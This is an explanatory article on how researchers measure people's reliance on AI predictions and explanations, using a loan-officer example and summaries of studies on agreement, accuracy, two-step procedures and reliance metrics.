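# Measuring How Much People Rely on AI Explanations When They Make Decisions

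## What a person sees when an AI gives advice with an explanation

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Judges see risk assessments before they set bail, and radiologists see a list of suspected findings beside an X-ray. Many of these systems also explain their recommendations. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop these explanations in the hope that they will help people know when to follow a recommendation and when to overrule it. It is hard to tell whether they do, because the record of a decision usually includes the outcome but not what led to it.

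For example, a bank's loan officer might be reviewing an application to borrow $15,000 over four years. The file lists the applicant's income of $42,000, eleven months in the current job, $9,000 of other debt and two missed card payments in the past year. The officer can also open the applicant's bank statements and a letter from the employer. The bank's AI system shows its prediction, "will default", on the same screen. Below it are the features that most influenced the prediction, in order: missed payments, time in the job and existing debt. The officer reads some or all of this and refuses the loan.

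The applicant's file is the *instance*, the case to be decided, including all the information about it that the officer can see. "Will default" is the *prediction*, also called the advice. The list of features is the *explanation*, whatever the interface presents as the reason for the prediction. The bank statements and the letter are *evidence*, source material about the instance that the officer can inspect directly. On a crowded screen, it is easy to confuse evidence, which bears on whether the applicant will repay, with the explanation, which describes how the model reached its prediction.

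Researchers build their test interfaces along similar lines. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, divided a loan-approval screen into sections for the loan's attributes, the AI information and the explanation. The AI information included the model's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy on past cases. The confidence or accuracy figure could sway a loan officer by itself.

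### Kinds of explanation

The list on the loan officer's screen is a *feature-importance* explanation, which scores each feature by how strongly it pushed the model towards or away from its prediction. SHAP is a common method for computing these scores. An explanation by *similar examples* shows cases that resemble this one and the model's answers for them. A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the instance that would have reversed the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) popularised the example of a lender that turns down an applicant earning £30,000 but would have made the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. Some interfaces instead show a *rule*, a set of if-then conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer.

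The newer form of explanation is *free text from a language model*. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had GPT-4o turn the three features with the largest SHAP contributions into a short prose explanation. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) calls this kind of translation typical and raises the worry that the prose sounds more plausible than the bare scores without making the model more transparent.

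An explanation's content and format can vary separately. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) presented the same feature-importance information as coloured highlights in a data table, as a bar chart and as a paragraph of text. An experiment that compares a bar chart of feature importance with a set of similar examples changes both content and format.

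People can also infer more from an explanation than it states. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. An automated system turns her down and suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000. She may reason that if her pay rises to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and qualify at 34. But her age and income will also have changed by then, and if the model is complex, a $14,000 balance may not be enough for someone with her new age and income.

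### How the instance, the prediction and the explanation connect

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines an explanation as a function of the features that the model received and the prediction that it gave. The model computes a prediction *ŷ* = *f*(*x*) from the features *x*, and the explanation method then computes *z* = *E*(*ŷ*, *x*). So everything on the officer's screen comes from the file. The file can affect her decision either directly, through the prediction, or through the list of features.

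Reliance is hard to measure mostly because the person and the model see the same facts about a case. Two missed payments push the model towards "will default", and they also push an experienced loan officer towards refusal, whether or not she has looked at the model's output. Her decision can therefore match the prediction even if the prediction had no effect on her. *Agreement*, the share of final decisions that match the prediction, includes her refusal in either case.

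The officer may also have information that the model lacks. The employer's letter might say that the applicant's contract is about to become permanent, which is not in the model's input. Guo, Ustun and Hullman allow for extra information in their definitions and give the example of a clinician who can observe a patient directly. Such information gives a person good reason to overrule a prediction that was reasonable given the model's inputs.

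An explanation contains no new facts about the loan applicant, so it would be worthless to an ideal reasoner who had already extracted everything from the file. A real loan officer may have skipped an entry, and the explanation's list of features may draw her attention to it. The list may also help her judge the model. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways this can happen. She can judge *relevance*, for instance if the list includes a feature that should play no part in a credit decision, or *mechanism*, for instance if the model has treated a higher income as a sign of greater risk. Both judgements draw on what she already knows about lending. The paper illustrates this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links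 this string of letters to the sports category, but not whether the model is right to do so.

A list of reasons may also reassure an officer simply by being there, making the prediction look well founded whatever the list contains.

A loan officer who makes better decisions with the AI's output on screen may have learned to recognise when the model errs, or the prediction may simply have given her a better idea of which applicants default. Chen and colleagues argue that experimental data cannot show which of these happened without further assumptions about what people know.

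### Reliance, use and trust

A person's decision can match an AI's prediction even if the prediction didn't influence her, so the useful definitions of reliance also consider what she would have decided without it. She shows *reliance on the prediction* when she adopts it and would have decided differently without it. For the prediction "will default", her decisions with and without the prediction can combine in four ways.

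| Decision without the prediction | Decision with the prediction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | Agreement without reliance |
| Approve | Refuse | Reliance on the prediction |
| Approve | Approve | Disagreement; the prediction did not change the decision |
| Refuse | Approve | The officer moved away from the prediction |

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same idea in the notation of causal inference. For a case *i*, *D*ᵢ(1) is a person's decision with the AI's recommendation and *D*ᵢ(0) is their decision without it. The paper applies this notation to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly selected subset of hearings. A researcher can observe only one of the two decisions in each hearing. The same limit makes the top two rows of the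 table look identical in a bank's records, so a researcher has to estimate the missing decision from other evidence, such as an earlier answer by the same officer or the decisions of comparable officers who saw no prediction.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's level of reliance as the probability that they choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The measure is undefined when the two are the same.

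*Use of the explanation* is separate from reliance on the prediction. A person uses the explanation if their decision could have been different without it or with different content in it. The officer might refuse the loan because of the words "will default" without looking at the list, in which case she relies on the prediction but doesn't use the explanation. Or she might see missed payments at the top of the list, check the bank statements, and find that the bank itself caused the delay. If she then approves the loan, but would have refused it after seeing only "will default", she has used the explanation and has not relied on the prediction.

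The prediction and its explanation are hard to separate in practice because the explanation often reveals the prediction. If an interface hides the words "will default" but lists reasons to expect default, a person can easily infer the prediction.

People can use an explanation without benefiting from it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman define the *behavioural value* of an explanation as the score people can expect when they see the instance, the prediction and the explanation, minus the score they can expect when they see only the instance and the prediction. Suppose that, across 100 loan files, the list of features turns ten wrong decisions into right ones and ten right decisions into wrong ones. If every file counts equally, the behavioural value is zero, even though the explanation changed twenty decisions.

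*Trust* is an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires, whereas reliance is behaviour that they can observe. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) uses an older definition, in which a person who trusts a machine expects it to help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect it. A loan officer with forty files to clear before noon may follow a system she distrusts, and another who trusts the system may still overrule it on an applicant whose employer she knows.

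Scharowski and colleagues point out that some experimenters have used "trust" to mean the percentage of cases in which people followed the AI's advice, while others have used it to mean a score on a survey. Anyone comparing two findings about trust has to check which of these the researchers measured.

More reliance is not necessarily better. Following a wrong prediction is *overreliance*, and rejecting a right one is *underreliance*. *Discernment* is the ability to follow predictions when they are right and override them when they are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews research on much the same ability under the name "appropriate reliance". Guo, Wu and colleagues instead say that a person over-relies when she follows the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would, regardless of the outcome of any single case.

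### One-step and two-step procedures

Interfaces differ in when they show the AI's output. In the *one-step procedure*, the officer sees the prediction and explanation as soon as she opens the file. In the *two-step procedure*, she first sees the file without the AI's output and records an *initial decision*. The system then shows her the output, and she makes a *final decision*, which is the one that counts. If her initial decision differed from the prediction and her final decision matches it, she has *switched*.

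In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues compared a one-step and a two-step procedure in an experiment with veterinary radiologists. In the one-step procedure, radiologists saw each X-ray and the AI's findings together. In the two-step procedure, they entered provisional diagnoses first and then clicked a button to see the findings. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses the terms "AI-first" and "human-first" for these procedures, while Raees and Papangelis use "concurrent" and "sequential". The two-step procedure originated in psychological research on advice between people, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do with the advice. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the number of studies with an AI as the advisor increased sharply around 2020.

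Researchers adapt the two-step procedure to their purposes. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants to rate their confidence in both their initial and final decisions. They also had participants identify the features the AI had highlighted, to make sure they read the explanation. This check produces cleaner data, but a bank would not require it of its loan officers. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants received advice only when it contradicted their initial decision. This saves time, but participants learn that getting no advice means the advice would have agreed with them.

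The one-step procedure is closer to how many people would encounter such a system at work, but it doesn't show what the officer would have decided alone. The two-step procedure does, though imperfectly. An officer might have changed her mind on a second look at the file with no AI involved, and committing to an answer can alter how she treats the advice that follows. If her initial decision already matches the prediction, the advice may still stop her from reconsidering, but this effect won't appear as a switch. Most importantly for the study of explanations, the second step usually reveals the prediction and the explanation together, so a switch is evidence of their combined effect and can't show how much each contributed.

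### Why designers and overseers want to know

The answer determines what the people who build these systems should fix. If loan officers respond to "will default" and ignore the list beneath it, a better list will change little, and builders should instead make the model more accurate or state its confidence clearly. If the list does sway officers, its faults are dangerous because a misleading list can lead them to reject a correct prediction. And if officers make good decisions mostly by using the bank statements, the best improvement may be to make those easier to open.

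Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, expects people who supervise high-risk systems to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly and override it. In the UK, according to the law firm Wiggin, special rules apply to significant decisions about people that are "solely automated", meaning that they lack meaningful human involvement. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), notes evidence that organisations implement such involvement inconsistently. A briefing on the website of Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD (2025), lists among its "wrong assumptions" the idea that a supervising human is enough to make a decision non-automated.

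These duties are difficult to check from the outside. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines the problem of enforcing a requirement that people be aware of their own bias. A bank can easily document that its loan officers had a list of reasons on the screen and a button for overruling the prediction. But to show that the officers' judgement made a difference, it would need to know what they would have decided without the AI.

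## What agreement and accuracy can and cannot show

A bank's records usually contain the prediction and the officer's final decision for every application, and the outcome for some. These records can be used to calculate agreement, the share of decisions that match the prediction, and accuracy, the share of decisions that are right. Both figures are easy to calculate but also easy to misread, because they depend on many things besides the AI's influence.

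### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a loan officer can only approve or refuse a loan. Refusal is right if the applicant would default, and approval is right otherwise. Her decision *follows* the AI's prediction if the two agree and *overrides* it if they differ. These terms describe only whether the decision and the prediction agree, so her decision can count as following a prediction she never read.

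| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer follows | Right decision | Wrong decision |
| Officer overrides | Wrong decision | Right decision |

Agreement is the total of the top row. Accuracy is the total of the two cells that contain right decisions:

accuracy = share of cases where the AI is right and the person follows it + share of cases where the AI is wrong and the person overrides it

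This identity holds only when the task has two options. With more options, a person can override a wrong prediction and still choose a wrong answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82% with the AI, and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. Although they judge the AI equally well, their accuracies with it differ by 27 points.

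### Agreement without influence

If an officer and an AI are each right on 70% of applications and their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of applications (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 9% (0.3 × 0.3). With only two options, they also agree whenever both are wrong, so they agree on 58% of applications even if the officer never sees the AI's output.

For two independent observers with accuracies *p* and *m*, the expected agreement is *pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*), which rises quickly as both improve. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, gives the example of two such observers who are each 95% accurate and therefore agree 90.5% of the time.

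Real data come close to the formula. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) paired the AI's answers with those of people who had not seen them. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, and the two agreed on 51% of reviews, as the formula predicts. When the task was to judge whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and the two agreed on 78% of reviews, close to the predicted 76%. An analyst who saw only the 78% might have concluded that people relied heavily on the AI, even though they had not seen its answers.

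But a loan officer and a model that read the same file will often misjudge the same applicants, so their errors may not be independent. If each is right on 70 of 100 cases and they err on the same 30, they agree on all 100. If they never err on the same case, they agree on 40. So any agreement between 40% and 100% is possible even if the model has no influence on the officer.

Researchers who compare image classifiers have a partial remedy. *Error consistency*, the subject of *Beyond accuracy* (2020), subtracts the expected agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest possible excess:

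κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The correction is necessary because accurate classifiers agree more often than inaccurate ones anyway, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out. If the officer and the AI agreed on 80% of cases instead of the expected 58%, κ would be 0.52. In the vision research, the people and the models never see each other's answers, so a positive κ means that they find the same images hard. In a bank, κ would rise if officers and the AI found the same cases hard, and also if the AI influenced the officers, so a positive κ is not evidence of influence. The bank would also need to know how accurate its officers are without the AI, which its records don't show.

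### Three officers with the same AI

Accuracy takes the outcome into account, but it has a similar weakness. Suppose the AI is right on 70 of 100 applications, and three officers each decide all 100.

| Officer | Follows right predictions | Follows wrong predictions | Overrides wrong predictions | Overrides right predictions | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 70% |
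| B | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 90% |
| C | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 70% |

A and B agree with the AI equally often, but B overrides only wrong predictions, while half of A's overrides replace a correct prediction with a wrong decision. A manager who looked only at agreement would miss this difference. A and C are equally accurate, although C accepts every prediction and A overrides the AI on one application in five, so looking only at accuracy would not distinguish them.

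### How persuasion raises accuracy

Accuracy can also rise when nobody has become better at judging the AI. Suppose an officer follows 60% of predictions, chosen at random. She follows 42 of the 70 right predictions and overrides 12 of the 30 wrong ones, so 54% of her decisions are right. If the bank then adds an explanation that makes her follow 80% of predictions, still at random, she follows 56 right predictions and overrides 6 wrong ones. Her accuracy rises to 62%, though she still can't tell a right prediction from a wrong one.

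In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove that if an AI's accuracy is *a* and a person follows a random share *f* of its predictions, her expected accuracy is (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*f*. If the AI is right 70% of the time, raising *f* by ten percentage points raises her expected accuracy by four points. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same increase raises it by eight. The highest expected accuracy she can reach this way is the AI's own, which she gets by following every prediction.

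A similar rule applies to real officers, who don't follow the AI at random. When an officer and an AI disagree in a two-option task, exactly one of them is right, so the one with the higher overall accuracy is right in most of their disagreements. An explanation that persuades her regardless of whether the AI is right will therefore improve her accuracy if the AI is more accurate than she is, and reduce it if the AI is less accurate. Fok and Weld expect this pattern from most explanations, because explanations tend to increase trust whether or not the prediction is right.

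Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) observed something close to this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw a written explanation. Explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points, a small and rather uncertain gain. When the AI was right, people followed it 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without. When it was wrong, they overrode it 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy rose because people followed the AI more often, with no sign that they had become better at catching its errors.

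The same experiment varied whether people saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these two verdicts matched. A match didn't make the AI more likely to be right, but people found it convincing. On listings where the verdicts matched, showing them made people follow right predictions more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) and override wrong ones less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Accuracy still rose by 3.8 percentage points because right predictions were three times as common as wrong ones.

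*Signal detection theory* offers a way to separate better judgement from greater willingness to accept advice. Berger and colleagues treat following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. If *Z* converts a proportion into its position on the normal curve, then:

- discrimination: *d′* = *Z*(hit rate) − *Z*(false-alarm rate)
- response bias: *c* = −½ [*Z*(hit rate) + *Z*(false-alarm rate)]

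A higher *d′* means a person is better at telling right advice from wrong, and a negative *c* means they tend to accept advice whether it is right or wrong. In the car experiment, accuracy was 61.8% for people who saw only the overall verdict and 66.9% for those who also saw the separate verdicts and the explanations. *d′* was 0.31 in the first group and 0.38 in the second, while *c* was −0.31 and −0.56, so most of the difference was in willingness to accept advice.

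Berger and colleagues ran a similar analysis on 16 experimental conditions with explanations, covering about 50,000 decisions, and found no consistent change in either quantity. So we can't assume that explanations always persuade. Berger and colleagues also found that people can be too reluctant to accept advice. In the hotel-review task, where the AI was far more accurate than the participants, simply accepting more advice would have helped them considerably.

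### When a person can improve on the AI

Much of the case for keeping a person in charge is that she will catch the AI's mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues work out when this can make the final decisions more accurate than the AI alone. An officer changes the AI's result only when she overrides it, so:

final accuracy − AI accuracy = share of wrong predictions she overrides − share of right predictions she overrides

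Both shares are percentages of all cases. Officer B is 20 points more accurate than the AI because she overrides 20 wrong predictions and no right ones. Officer A overrides ten wrong predictions and ten right ones, and so is as accurate as the AI. The participants in the car experiment overrode right predictions in 20.8% of all trials and wrong ones in 9.7%, so their average accuracy was about 11 points below the AI's.

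An officer who overrides the AI too often can't beat its accuracy, however well she chooses which predictions to override. If the AI is wrong on 30 of 100 applications and she overrides 60 or more, at least half of her overrides must reverse correct predictions. To beat the AI, she therefore has to agree with it on more than 40% of applications. In general, her agreement has to exceed 2*a* − 100%, where *a* is the AI's accuracy in per cent. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 80%. High agreement doesn't prevent her from beating the AI unless she accepts every prediction. An officer who agrees with it on 95% of cases can still beat it if most of her overrides correct its mistakes.

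Schoeffer and colleagues also derive the range of accuracy possible at each level of agreement. If the AI is right *a*% of the time and an officer agrees with it on *g*% of cases, her accuracy lies between |*a* + *g* − 100|% and 100 − |*a* − *g*|%. For example, if the AI is right 70% of the time and she agrees with it on 80% of cases, her accuracy can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. She can be perfectly accurate only if her rate of agreement equals the AI's accuracy, because she must override every wrong prediction and no others.

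They use these results to reinterpret earlier experiments. One, by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), compared static explanations with interactive ones. Another, by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), compared no explanation with explanations that highlighted either task-relevant or gendered features. The last column of the table below applies the formula for random following to each group's level of agreement.

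| Experiment and condition | AI accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy | Expected from random following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu: static explanations | 67.4% | 85.9% | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| Liu: interactive explanations | 67.4% | 87.9% | 60.7% | 63.2% |
| Schoeffer: no explanation | 57.1% | 59.6% | 59.5% | 51.4% |
| Schoeffer: task-relevant features | 57.1% | 61.0% | 56.9% | 51.6% |
| Schoeffer: gendered features | 57.1% | 56.5% | 58.0% | 50.9% |

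Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two experiments, since every group scored near 60%. People in Liu's experiment did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random, while those in Schoeffer's did five to eight points better than random overrides would have. In Schoeffer's experiment, explanations showing task-relevant features raised agreement and those showing gendered features lowered it, but accuracy was slightly lower with either kind than with no explanation.

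Schoeffer and colleagues give each group a score, *Q*, which places its accuracy within the possible range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Liu's groups score 0.29 and 0.22, and Schoeffer's score between 0.50 and 0.53. Part of this gap comes from the scale itself, because a person who followed the AI's advice at random would score about 0.33 in Liu's experiment and 0.43 in Schoeffer's. The score is therefore less comparable across studies than Schoeffer and colleagues suggest.

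A third experiment, by Tejeda and colleagues (2022), shows that the right amount of agreement does not guarantee good decisions. People classified everyday images with help from an AI that was right 59.1% of the time. When they had to answer alone first, their rate of agreement with the AI moved closer to 59.1%, but their accuracy fell.

### The case for accuracy

A good reply to all this is that the decisions affect applicants and banks however the officer reached them. Fok and Weld argue that overall performance is a better objective than appropriate reliance, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman hold that an explanation is valuable only insofar as it improves decisions. On this view, an explanation that persuades officers to follow the AI is good if the AI is more accurate than they are.

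Fok and Weld add that the usual way of grading reliance, by whether the AI turned out to be right in each case, gives odd results. They describe two loan applications with identical details and the same AI advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. An officer who followed the advice both times would be graded as relying on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, though she could not have told the cases apart.

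Guo, Wu and colleagues point out another contradiction. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the lost accuracy came from following wrong predictions, which counts as overreliance. The same problem arises with Officer C. All 30 of her errors are overreliance, but if she responded by overriding ten predictions at random, she could expect to change seven right decisions to wrong ones and correct only three errors. Both groups of critics prefer to judge reliance by its expected results, which requires a model of the ideal decision-maker.

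The defence is convincing for deciding whether to show the explanation next month, with the same model and the same kind of applicant, but less so for predicting what happens when conditions change. If the gain came from persuasion, it will turn into a loss once the AI becomes less accurate than the officers, for instance because the bank starts lending to people unlike those in the AI's training data. Officers who had learned to spot bad predictions would be better protected. The bank could also get the full benefit of persuasion more cheaply by letting the AI decide. Fok and Weld themselves call it naive to think that a person who blindly trusts a superior AI provides meaningful oversight, though they accept that some rules require a human decision.

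Accuracy can stay the same even when explanations influence people's decisions, because an explanation can correct some decisions and introduce errors in others. This could have happened in the experiments covered by a meta-analysis that Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite. Across its 106 experiments, explanations did not significantly improve the quality of AI-assisted decisions.

### What to report beside accuracy

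The most useful figures to add to agreement and accuracy are the rates at which people followed right predictions and wrong ones. If a study of a two-option task omits these rates, readers can often calculate them. The share of all cases in which people followed a right prediction is (agreement + accuracy + AI accuracy − 100%) / 2. For officer A, that is (80 + 70 + 70 − 100) / 2, or 60%, and the other three cells can be found by subtraction.

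A study should also report the accuracy of people without the AI and of people who saw the prediction without an explanation. Readers need the first figure to judge whether following the AI more often would help or hurt accuracy. They need the second to attribute any change to the explanation, because a comparison with unaided people mixes the effects of the prediction and the explanation.

The number of overrides matters too, because a few lucky ones can make a person seem to improve on the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on seven of ten cases and a person follows seven of its predictions at random, the person has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI. A larger study doesn't always solve this. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 cases and the person follows 95 of its predictions at random, the chance is about 31%, because the result depends on only five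 overrides.

Accuracy also counts every error equally, whereas a bank may lose far more from a default than from turning away a good customer. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time, and the interfaces differed in whether they gave a recommendation, an explanation or tools for exploring the evidence. Accuracy did not differ significantly between interfaces. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they declared a theme present, and this shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. Requiring less evidence leads to fewer missed themes but more false alarms. If recommendations had a similar effect on predictions of default, the bank would catch more defaulters but refuse more people who would have repaid, and its overall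 accuracy might stay the same.

Even the full set of counts can't establish that the AI influenced anyone. The officer who works with her screen off and is right 70% of the time agrees with 49 of the AI's 70 right predictions (70%) and 9 of its 30 wrong ones (30%). Officer A agrees with 86% of the right ones and 67% of the wrong ones. The first officer therefore looks much better at judging the AI, although she never saw its predictions and judged only the applicants. To distinguish skill at judging the AI from skill at judging applicants, a researcher needs to know what each officer would have decided without the prediction.

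## Comparing a person's decisions before and after the advice

The two-step procedure records the loan officer's decision before and after she sees the AI's output. A researcher can then set aside the applications on which she and the AI initially agreed and look at what she did when they disagreed.

### Eight patterns of decisions

The person's initial decision, the AI's prediction and the person's final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of labelling these patterns in published research. The *traditional view* uses only the prediction and the final decision. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the *appropriateness view*, which labels only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The *dominance view*, from Cabitza and colleagues (2023), labels all eight patterns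 by whether the AI's involvement ended well or badly.

| Initial decision | Prediction | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | – | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
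| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | – | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance |

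Suppose the AI wrongly predicts that a reliable applicant will default, and the officer refuses the loan. Traditionally, this counts as overreliance even if she had already decided to refuse. Schemmer and colleagues object that it matters, especially ethically, whether the AI's advice changed her decision from right to wrong or she would have been wrong without it.

They leave out the four patterns in which the officer and the AI initially agree, for two reasons. If she then keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she changes it even though the AI confirmed it, it is doubtful whether "reliance" describes what she did.

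In the dominance view, "overreliance" means any case in which a person gives up her own answer for the AI's. If the switch corrects her mistake, it is "beneficial overreliance". That phrase would be a contradiction under the usual definition of overreliance, which is following a wrong prediction.

The patterns also fit two-option tasks better than others. When naming a bird's species, for example, the person and the AI can both be wrong but give different answers. A person who then switches to the AI's answer has clearly relied on it, but her case falls in the first row of the table, which is left out of the appropriateness view.

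### Which measures researchers use

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, most published between 2023 and 2025. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Twenty used a two-step procedure and four used a one-step procedure, so some used both.

| Measure | Experiments that reported it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
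| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Agreement | 8 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 7 or 8 (the review gives both figures) |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

These counts make the field look more careful than it is, because Raees and Papangelis excluded experiments that measured reliance only by accuracy, agreement or switching. Their review also defines overreliance in two different ways. The main text describes it as agreeing with incorrect advice, while the formula in the appendix divides the number of right initial decisions that people changed to wrong ones by the number of all initial disagreements. An officer who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its prediction would count towards overreliance under the main text's definition but not under the appendix's.

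### Measures of how far people move

The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes her decision to match the prediction. If the officer disagrees with the AI on 30 applications and switches to its answer on 12 of them, her switch fraction is 12/30, or 0.4.

*Weight of advice* is the equivalent for numerical judgements:

weight of advice = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|

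If the officer estimates a 30% chance of default, the AI predicts 50% and she revises her estimate to 45%, the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75, because she has moved three-quarters of the way towards the AI's prediction. But if she had lowered her estimate to 15%, the formula would also give 0.75, because it measures the distance she moved and not the direction. A related measure, the *weight of own estimate*, differs between the two cases. It divides the distance between the advice and the final answer by the distance between the advice and the initial answer, which gives 0.25 if she moves to 45% and 1.75 if she moves to 15%.

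When the decision is to approve or refuse, the weight of advice can only be 0 or 1, and its average over the disagreements is the switch fraction. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither measure accounts for whether a change improved the decision.

### Corrected mistakes and lost right answers

Schemmer and colleagues split the disagreements by who was right. Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, *relative AI reliance* is the share in which she corrected her answer. Among cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong, *relative self-reliance* is the share in which she kept her answer. Both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal.

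Suppose a bank tests two interfaces on 100 applications. With either interface, the officer's first decision matches the AI's on 70 applications, and both are right on 60 of these. On another 20, her first decision is wrong and the AI is right, and on the last 10 the reverse is true. She changes her mind only when the AI disagrees with her.

| | Interface 1 | Interface 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
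| Right answers lost, out of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Net gain in right answers | 8 | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Her accuracy rises from 70% to 78% with both interfaces, but for different reasons. With Interface 1, she switches to the AI's answer in 50% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 20% of those where it is wrong, so she shows some discernment. With Interface 2, she switches in 80% of both, so her accuracy rises only because the AI is right in two-thirds of their disagreements.

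The difference would matter if the AI got worse. Suppose it were right in only 10 of the 30 disagreements, and she kept switching at the same rates. With Interface 1, she would correct five mistakes and abandon four right answers, a net gain of one. With Interface 2, she would correct eight mistakes and abandon sixteen right answers, a net loss of eight.

The two measures have to be read together, because an officer who ignores the AI has a perfect relative self-reliance of 1 but a relative AI reliance of 0. An officer who always adopts the AI's answer has the reverse. In both cases the measures add up to 1, as they do for anyone who switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. A total above 1 means the officer switches more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. The total is 1.3 for Interface 1 and 1.0 for Interface 2.

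Both officers in this example are less accurate than the AI, which is right on 80 of the 100 applications. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for results better than those of both the person alone and the AI alone, so neither interface achieves it by their definition.

### What the two measures reveal about explanations

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with 200 participants, one of whom they later excluded. Each person judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with the AI's answer. For half of the participants, the interface also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them.

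| | Prediction only | Prediction and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Initial accuracy | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Final accuracy | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People who saw explanations corrected more of their mistakes, a borderline significant difference (*p* = 0.05). Their relative self-reliance fell slightly, but the drop was well within the range of chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced underreliance without simply making people follow the AI more.

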